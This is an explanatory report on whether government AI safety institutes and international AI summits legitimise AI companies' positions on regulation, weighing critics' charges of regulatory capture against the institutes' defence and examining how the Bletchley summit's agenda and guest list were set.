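# Do AI safety institutes and AI summits legitimise industry positions on regulation?

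## What the institutes and summits are, and what critics say about them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate them. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one by October 2024. The British government held the first of a series of intergovernmental AI summits at Bletchley Park, also in November 2023.

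The institutes and summits bring officials into regular contact with the companies that build the most capable models. Critics say this contact legitimises what those companies want from regulation, because attaching an official body's name or process to a company's position makes it look proper and authoritative. Defenders reply that governments needed knowledge of these models and access to them, and that cooperation was the quickest way to get both.

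### What an institute does

The institutes' main work is testing AI models to learn what they can do and how they behave, which specialists call evaluation. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, lists the usual methods. Some tests run a set of tasks automatically. In "red-teaming", experts try to make a model produce harmful output. "Uplift" studies measure how much better people perform with the model's help than without it. In agent tests, evaluators give the model some autonomy and watch what it does. The tests mostly cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control, and how easily a user can get around a model's safeguards.

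The institutes focus most on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold. The governments at Bletchley described them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so which models qualify changes whenever a company releases a more capable one.

An institute can test a released model much as any customer could. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its release, is harder to arrange but more useful, since the company can still fix what the testers find. In 2026 NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, announced agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies also test their own models, often under a safety framework, which is a written policy on which model capabilities require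 which safeguards. A company might promise tighter security and stricter filters once tests show that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon.

The institutes' work also includes research and standards. The UK institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The US institute published draft guidelines in July 2024 on managing the misuse of powerful models, with advice on setting risk thresholds and preventing theft of a model. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to adopt tests built by others.

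Most institutes, by design, can't order a company to do anything. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), wrote that the new body "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues give practical reasons for this. A body that hands out penalties or budgets needs elaborate procedures to keep it fair and transparent, and these slow it down. A small technical body can move fast and stay out of some political fights, but it has to ask for what it needs.

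### The main bodies

| Jurisdiction | Founded | Parent ministry | Legal powers | Current name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | AI Security Institute |
| US | November 2023 | Department of Commerce, through NIST | None | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Japan | February 2024 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | None | AI Safety Institute |
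| Singapore | May 2024 | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | None | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Basis in statute since January 2026; the government enforces the law | AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
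| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
| India | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| EU | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | European AI Office |

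The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took its present name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The name changed to CAISSI in autumn 2026, following a September executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's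 new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The rest of this report uses CAISI. The body does not yet have its own statute, but in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The EU AI Office is the exception in the table because it sits inside the body that enforces the EU's AI law, though it has an AI safety unit and tests models much as an institute does. South Korea falls somewhere between, since its AI Act gives the institute a legal basis and sets safety duties for makers of very large models, but enforcement is light. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported a grace period of at least a year with no investigations or sanctions, fines capped at 30 million won (about $20,300), and a government view that no existing model anywhere met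 the threshold for the safety duties.

### The international network

The institutes' network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is not a member. The network dates from November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its *Mission Statement*, the heads of the member bodies pledged to work towards technical alignment on research, testing and guidance.

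In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside company leaders and civil society groups. By then they had completed their first joint guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping results comparable.

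### The summits

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, hosted by the UK: the AI Safety Summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024, Seoul, hosted by South Korea and the UK: the AI Seoul Summit, which produced the Seoul Declaration, alongside a set of safety pledges by companies.
- February 2025, Paris, hosted by France: the AI Action Summit, which produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet.
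- February 2026, New Delhi, hosted by India: the AI Impact Summit, which produced the New Delhi Declaration.
- 2027, Geneva, with Switzerland as host: the next in the series.

None of these documents is legally binding. The titles changed as the agenda widened. The London think tank Chatham House, in *Do AI summits work?* (2026), observed that safety and security once defined the agenda but now compete for attention with promises to speed up AI and spread its use.

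### The charge, in its three forms

Critics who say the institutes and summits serve industry can mean different things, and evidence for one complaint may not support another.

Some critics say that companies prefer to talk about the dramatic dangers of future models, that officials have adopted the same priorities, and that the harms AI products already do get less attention than they deserve. Critics of UK AISI can point to a narrowing of its planned work. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned for the institute to examine biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy along with weapons and loss of control. In his letter of February 2025, Kyle wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kore and Dhawan quote Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warned that this could leave "a whole range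 of harms to people and society unaddressed". But the change shows only what the institute works on. A minister announced it, and he said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. To support their complaint, critics have to show that companies wanted the narrower list and helped to bring it about.

Critics also say that institutes depend on the companies they test, which could be true even if officials chose every problem themselves. An institute without legal powers needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. It also hires from the same small pool of experts as the companies. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" and a staff that includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics worry that testers who could lose their access will avoid embarrassing the firms that grant it. They also worry that even a scrupulous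 test lets a company tell customers and legislators that a government has examined its model, whatever the test covered.

Araujo and colleagues accept that closeness to industry, though productive, might affect impartiality. They also think governments have some leverage, because a company that refuses to cooperate may face stronger enforcement later. That leverage presumably weakens when companies stop expecting a law.

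Finally, Kore and Dhawan report that some critics argue governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation. A minister under pressure to legislate could point to an institute and a signed declaration as proof of action. The minister could also say that the science is not ready, because the institute's research will always leave open questions. The British plan of 2023 put understanding first, to "inform our regulatory framework" later, but set no date for that second step.

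NIST's task list for CAISI comes closer to supporting the charge than anything in the British papers. It includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and it makes the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. A testing body therefore has the explicit job of opposing some foreign regulation. Still, the wording comes from the Commerce Department, and an administration can dislike foreign regulation without any company prompting it. South Korea and the EU also show that a government can have both a testing body and a law. This version of the charge therefore depends on whether the British and American institutes in particular have taken the place of laws that would otherwise have passed, which remains an open question.

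### The defence

One argument for the institutes is that outsiders could not verify how companies tested their models. In 2023, only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced models, most of the tests took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could check the results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made this argument when it founded UK AISI, and added that developers' safety research followed no common standard. Another argument is that governments should run the tests that need secrets companies don't have. For example, a tester may need classified knowledge of how a weapon works to judge whether a model's advice on it is dangerous.

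The department concluded from this that governments can write effective rules for AI only if they understand it better than they did. This argument contradicts the charge of delay, because it implies that an institute helps governments prepare to regulate. An institute can also pass on information that competition law and trade secrets make it hard for firms to share with each other directly.

Governments can also set up institutes faster than statutory bodies. The UK announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and had turned it into an institute by November. The EU, which took the statutory route, began designing its institution in 2021 and launched the AI Office in early 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. A government that had waited for legal powers before testing any models would have missed several generations of them. Governments still need expertise quickly. In July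 2026, after Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos model, the Japanese cabinet called for a significantly stronger AI Safety Institute, to be built up with foreign agencies and AI companies, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

Defenders also compare the institutes with the alternatives. A public tester that depends on companies for access may be a poor substitute for a regulator, but Araujo and colleagues think it is less open to capture by particular interests than an industry-run body would be. Chatham House makes a similar argument about the summits. It expected little from the New Delhi summit and noted concerns that the organisers were sidelining civil society, but agreed that an imperfect summit is better than none.

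The argument from speed justifies starting with voluntary cooperation, but not, by itself, keeping the arrangement voluntary once an institute has its experts and methods. Much of the later dispute is about whether it should stay voluntary after that point.

### What companies ask for

"Industry" has never held one view on regulation. An industry position, in any useful sense, is what a named company or trade group asks of regulators at a given date. The requests fall roughly into four kinds:

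- No new rules. Existing law and the companies' own controls are enough.
- Voluntary testing. Government bodies may test models by agreement, and a company can decline. The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is of this type; the White House finalised it in August 2026, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.
- One federal standard in place of state laws. Under federal preemption, a US federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The standard itself could be strict or very weak.
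- Mandatory testing. The law requires tests of the most capable models, by a government body or an approved outsider.

A company can hold more than one of these positions at once, for instance by accepting mandatory tests on condition that the states withdraw. Companies also differ, and several have changed position since 2023.

Joint statements hide these differences. In September 2026 Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed a White House accord, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though "morally binding", and covers internal monitoring, independent outside assessments and board committees to receive the audits. A firm could sign such a text whether it wants no law at all or wants mandatory testing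 and sees the accord as a first step.

A single company's requests can be just as hard to interpret. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). More money would help a company that wants testing to stay voluntary, since a well-funded tester makes the voluntary system look adequate. It would also help a company that wants compulsory testing, because somebody would have to carry out the tests.

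## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

OpenAI's request for a better-funded CAISI doesn't by itself show whose interest the money would serve. Critics who suspect it would serve the industry usually speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry, by its own actions, steers regulation or policy away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars have written about capture for more than fifty years, and some of their work is about how often people allege it without proving it.

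### Stigler's theory

The best-known account of regulatory capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies try to use the state's power to compel people because they lack that power themselves. Stigler thought an industry might want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more to the industry than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it.

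Voters allow this because each of them loses little. Stigler's example was the limit on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A single driver had little reason to study the policy or campaign against it, but the oil companies had a strong reason to defend it and could reward helpful politicians with votes and money.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways had a motive to keep the limits low, above all where their own hauls were short, since trucks competed best over short distances. Stigler fitted this equation across the states:

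weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of highways with a good surface)

States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, rail hauls were longer and roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This fits the theory, but the equation doesn't directly measure what the railways did, and a state acting in the public interest might also allow heavier trucks on better roads. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are clearer evidence. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

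Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. The industries he described wanted regulation, whereas critics of the AI safety institutes mostly complain that companies are escaping it. His theory fits the AI industry best where a large company asks for rules that smaller rivals can't meet. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology firms that promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply.

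### A stricter standard of proof

Stigler later wrote that observers should work out what a law was meant to do from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this. Almost any policy makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. The two Harvard scholars ask anyone who claims capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
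- that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

They admit that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are far more common.

One of Carpenter and Moss's examples closely resembles the complaint about AI safety institutes. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' new federal regulator. Olney wrote that it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected.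 It doesn't show whether the commission went on to favour the railways. The same goes for any email in which an AI lobbyist welcomes a new institute.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, let no new trunk airline start up between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the closest any American agency comes to meeting their standard, but they still find the evidence that the airlines caused the policy incomplete.

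They also separate strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new agency. Under weak capture, the industry has made regulation worse, but the regulation still benefits the public on balance. They expect some weak capture to be fairly common. An AI safety institute that goes easy on companies in some respects could therefore still be worth having, and the remedy would be to reform it.

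The standard needs adapting to fit the institutes. Most of them don't regulate, so they have no rules for a company to influence. A critic has to show either that companies steered an institute's own work or that its existence changed what legislators did. The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggested inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed and asking whether policy has strayed from them. That works for an agency with a founding law, but UK AISI and CAISI have none. Their governments can rewrite the documents that set their tasks, as the British government did when it dropped bias from its institute's focus.

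### Influence without pressure

A company can influence officials by choosing what to tell them, without threatening or paying anybody. Officials who know less than the industry have to rely on what it tells them. The problem is worse in AI because the technology changes quickly and a few firms hold most of the knowledge and computing power. *Law Proofing the Future* lists these among the conditions that make an industry prone to capture.

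Dependence also has a benefit, however. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality*, an industry can win over an official either through lobbying that only shifts the official's preferences or by supplying information that also makes the policy better informed. If nothing could sway the official, the industry would have less reason to produce the information, so complete immunity from influence is not always best for the public. Defenders make a similar case for the institutes, which accept closeness to the companies in exchange for knowledge. But this is only a model, and it doesn't show how much closeness the knowledge justifies.

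Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* applied this idea to American financial regulators before the 2008 crash. According to ProMarket, he argued that banks won the regulators over partly by "convincing them that financial deregulation was in the public interest". He thought regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual standing, and people they know personally.

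Cultural capture is hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A regulator who has absorbed the industry's view believes it sincerely, and the belief may not come from any single meeting or payment. An official's denial therefore does not settle the question, and neither does past employment at a company. People whom an AI safety institute hires from OpenAI or Google DeepMind bring friendships and assumptions as well as skill, but some may have left because they disagreed with their employer. The useful evidence is how such officials behave when the company's interests conflict with the institute's task.

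In the pattern known as "Bootleggers and Baptists", the people with sincere motives are outside government. The economist Bruce Yandle took the name from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists' arguments made the bootleggers' interest easier to hide, and politicians could please both groups with one rule.

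The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists and large AI developers to the bootleggers. It argues that campaigners' warnings help incumbents obtain costly rules that smaller rivals can't afford. It concludes that private governance, through bodies such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters, would work better than law. The article explains why a large developer might want such rules but doesn't document a case in which one obtained them. Its remedy would also suit any company that wants no new law. The same mix of supporters could just as well produce a weak institution as a strict law. Campaigners might support voluntary testing because it is better than nothing, and some firms might support it to avoid a statute.

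### What experts report

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Its main evidence is 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, from January and February 2024. It also draws on the literature on capture, press reports and other public material. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans or people at European organisations. Nobody currently employed by a developer of general-purpose AI took part.

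The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which problems and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power steer research |
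| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to industry's technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events and personal ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations |

One expert named procedural obstruction, which means slowing down an official process, and one named information overload, which means sending officials more than they can read.

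The experts' examples of agenda-setting are directly relevant to testing bodies. A British interviewee described companies running workshops for policymakers that framed the question of which harms matter most. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. The British expert added that with such a framing, a political issue in which many groups have a stake is left to technicians. An institute that mainly measures things could have this effect even if no company asked for it.

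The experts mostly feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. This is some evidence that Stigler's original theory fits AI policy less well than the newer worry about too little regulation.

But most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. They worried about how much influence companies had and where it might lead. Wei and colleagues warn against saying that capture has already happened, and they add that companies, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sometimes make the accusation for their own ends.

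A count of 15 out of 17 means that people in 15 interviews considered a channel important, not that anyone saw it change a policy. The sample wasn't random, and showing people a list of channels probably affects which ones they mention. Some may also have been recalling the same news, since two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied for the AI company Mistral. The experts named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, so they had no agreed standard. They were also speaking about American policy in general, two or three months after the UK and US announced their institutes. Still, the interviews are a good guide to where to look, because much lobbying happens in private and people who have sat in the meetings know things that no public record contains.

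### What news stories record

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the whole range of tactics. A group of seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and combined their notes with earlier research on capture in industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. The result is a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups:

- Direct influence on policy (4 mechanisms): lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and economic threats against governments.
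- Conflicting involvement (3): jobs that pass between companies and government, unauthorised involvement in rule-making, and officials' stakes in companies.
- Market influence (4): for instance, setting standards through an industry consortium, or organising small firms to oppose a policy.
- Elusion of law (6): ignoring or misreading existing law, moving work elsewhere, exploiting weak jurisdictions, retaliation and bribery.
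- Influence on knowledge and debate (10): among them funding research, hyping technology, playing down harms, "ethics washing", and government adopting the industry's framing.

The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that the experts had built. The other 75 came from a Google News search covering the periods around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The Bletchley period also included the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by keyword and relevance down to 181, and sampled the 75 from those.

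Two people read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw and copied out the supporting passages. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had no match for the remaining 35. They discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. In an article about a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up, one reader saw economic coercion of the government and the other didn't. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

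The final count was 249 instances. Influence on knowledge and debate and elusion of law were among the most common groups. Within elusion of law, the paper gives 17% for disregarding existing laws and 14% for misinterpreting them, apparently as shares of the articles. Many of these cases concern copyright, privacy, competition and labour law, which the institutes do not work on. Almost half the articles also contained an argument justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

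These figures depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' own articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The experts found capture in every article they drew from their own collection, as would be expected, because they had built it from articles about regulation and capture. The Reuters sample is fairer, and 11 of its 75 stories showed no capture. But it reflects what one news agency chose to cover, so it misses influence that no journalist uncovered and can include a single well-reported affair several times.

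Birhane and colleagues say their results can't link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. The study therefore doesn't meet the standard of Carpenter and Moss, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim that it does, although they do call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The low initial agreement is another reason for caution, because if two trained readers often see different mechanisms in the same story, the totals depend heavily on how they settled their differences. The list of mechanisms is more useful than the counts because it names forms of influence that an investigator might otherwise overlook.

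### Agreement is not capture

Suppose a company says that the most urgent danger from AI is that it could help people make biological weapons, and an AI safety institute makes that danger its first priority. The institute may have copied the company, or both may have reached the same conclusion from the evidence. Decades of research found that agencies' decisions correlated with industry's wishes, but Carpenter (2013) points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that this correlation could come either from capture or from a public interest that happens to coincide with the industry's.

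Birhane and colleagues' category of government adopting the industry's framing shows why capture is hard to prove. It covers officials who repeat the industry's position while ignoring, refusing or diminishing others. An official who heard every side and found the company's argument better would also fit, having refused the other positions, and a short news story rarely reveals how the official decided.

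Agreement between an institute and industry is weak evidence of capture, but critics can point to timing and conflicting interests, which can be strong evidence. If an institute had other plans but changed its priorities just after a company asked, coincidence is less likely. Cases where the company's interest conflicts with the institute's task are better still, such as a test result that would embarrass the company or delay a product. Differences between companies also help, because an institute that sides with one developer against another can't simply be following "industry".

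Legitimation can also happen without capture, because an official body can reach its view honestly and still give a company authority that helps it in a debate about law. But that is a different complaint from capture. Official backing does no harm if the position deserves support. If a company claims that the backing covers more than the institute examined, the company is at fault, and so is the institute if it doesn't correct the claim.

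### Tests for each channel

Companies could have influence through one channel, such as access, pledges or staffing, and not through another, so the table below gives an observable test for each. Two of the channels also have evidence from outside AI, which comes from a model and experiments on how voluntary action by firms can forestall law, and from an experiment on whether it matters who pays an auditor. None of the tests settles what the public interest requires, so a critic still has to argue that separately.

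| Channel | Would count for the charge | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Summit agendas and guest lists | Hosts change a draft agenda or guest list because companies ask, and ignore similar requests from others | Hosts keep items that leading companies oppose, and civil society groups win changes too |
| Pledges | Officials adopt companies' existing policies as the pledge, and later laws add nothing to it | Pledges or later laws impose duties that the signatories had resisted |
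| Access to models | An institute drops or softens a test to keep access, or a company cuts access after a bad result | An institute keeps its access after harsh findings, or can compel a company to grant it |
| Publication | An institute withholds or rewrites an unfavourable result at a company's request | An institute publishes results that a named company disputes |
| Money and staff | Officials treat a former employer or a funder more gently than they treat comparable firms | Treatment doesn't vary with such ties, and officials with conflicts stand aside |
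| Political control | Ministers or the White House redirect an institute after specific companies press for the change | Politicians redirect it for reasons of their own, or against companies' wishes |
| Delay of law | Politicians drop or postpone a bill because testing or pledges exist, after companies urged them to | Legislators use an institute's findings to pass binding rules, or bills fail equally often where no institute exists |

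## Who sets the summits' agendas and who is invited

The host government has decided almost everything about each AI summit. It picks the theme and the guests, its officials and advisers draft the papers, and it leads the talks on the declaration. The series has no secretariat or membership rules, so a company that wants to shape a summit has to persuade only one government. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a report from an Oxford AI governance group, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observe that each summit's focus has largely followed its host's national priorities.

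Companies can take part at every step. Their chief executives can talk to the host country's head of government before the theme is set. Their staff can meet the officials who draft the papers, or write research that those officials use. The host can invite companies to the summit, including to small sessions with national leaders. Only governments sign the declaration, but the host can ask companies for pledges to publish beside it, as happened at Seoul.

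### How Bletchley got its theme

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives agreed to work closely with the government's new taskforce on advanced models, which later became UK AISI. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Sunak announced the summit in June.

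This sequence fits the critics' account, but companies weren't alone in raising the alarm. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that by the time of the announcement, hundreds of scientists had joined technology executives in signing a one-sentence letter comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak could have taken the theme from either group. None of these accounts describes a company asking for a summit or choosing its subject.

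Companies had early access to the officials who turned the theme into an agenda, but so did other groups. In early September, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), Sunak's two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began discussions with other countries and "a number of leading frontier AI organisations". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with civil society groups. The government also held four official preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

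Clifford was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, the start-up investment company he ran. The campaign group The Citizens, in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), pointed out that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. One of the summit's main planners therefore had a business tie to the head of a company with a strong interest in the summit. This is a good reason to check whether Google DeepMind got special treatment, but it isn't evidence that it did.

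The organisers settled on two kinds of risk, misuse (such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. They left out misinformation, bias and mass automation on the grounds that other forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already dealing with wider harms. Donelan argued that nobody had done in-depth international work solely on the most advanced models.

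Marsh disputed this in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, a critique for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He wrote that many well-funded organisations, often with links to leading technology companies, already worked on catastrophic risks, and that journalists liked the subject. He thought a government should use its influence to counterbalance interests that already have money and attention. He compared the €113 million that technology companies spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main funds for European civil society groups spends on AI advocacy. These figures show why critics expect companies to win such contests without any improper pressure, though they are not evidence of who influenced the British agenda.

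### Where "frontier AI" came from

The organisers built the agenda around the term "frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that OpenAI had coined it and that the government had let industry set the agenda. A search of news and academic databases in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) found that the phrase is older than that, although its meaning changed:

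- In 2018 China's science minister spoke of "key and frontier AI-related science issues", and a trade magazine described deep learning as frontier AI research. Both simply meant advanced work.
- On 6 July 2023 a group of researchers, some of them at AI companies, used the term for models that might be dangerous enough to need special regulation.
- On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded a trade body called the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.
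- In September the UK renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, with a definition that followed the researchers' version.
- The summit's own definition, models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, is close to the companies' wording. Officials acknowledged that they had drawn on definitions from both corporate and civil society groups.

OpenAI staff helped give the phrase the meaning that the summit adopted, although the company didn't invent the phrase itself. The July paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), had 24 authors. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The other 16 came from universities, think tanks and a law firm.

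The paper's proposals were stronger than anything the summit agreed. Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They discussed giving a supervisory authority power to punish companies that broke safety standards, and requiring a licence to release or develop a frontier model. The British government adopted the term "frontier" but not the licences. A follower of Stigler might argue that licences would have suited large companies by keeping out small ones, but the summit didn't introduce them. Anderljung and colleagues also note that their employers don't necessarily share the paper's views.

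The choice of the term "frontier AI" mattered more than its origin because a summit on frontier AI is about the newest models from a handful of companies. It leaves out most of the software already used to help decide who gets a loan or which streets the police patrol. The July paper called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems and treated frontier rules as one part of a wider policy. The term has lasted, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still defines it by capability.

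### The Bletchley guest list

The organisers first planned for about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported. About 150 came. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 120 governments and organisations besides the host:

| Type | Number | Examples |
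|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Royal Society, Stanford University |
| Industry and related | 40 | OpenAI, Alibaba, Palantir, techUK |
| Governments | 27 | US, China, Kenya, Ukraine |
| International bodies | 7 | UN, OECD, European Commission |

Half of the 40 industry bodies on the AI Safety Summit's attendee list had their headquarters in the US, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Some of the list's classifications are debatable, since Cohere For AI counts as academic or civil society, while Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, counts as industry. Industry bodies made up only about a third of the list. The other guests included well-known critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union.

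The second day was more exclusive. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants in the session that agreed a plan for testing new models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, was not among the countries. Governments said they would ensure that outside testers examined frontier models before and after release, and the companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models.

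Civil society representatives attended some of the second day's discussions, but the testing statement records agreement only between governments and companies. The companies therefore helped set the terms on which governments would examine them. However, no government there yet had a testing law to enforce, so governments would have had no models to test without the companies' cooperation.

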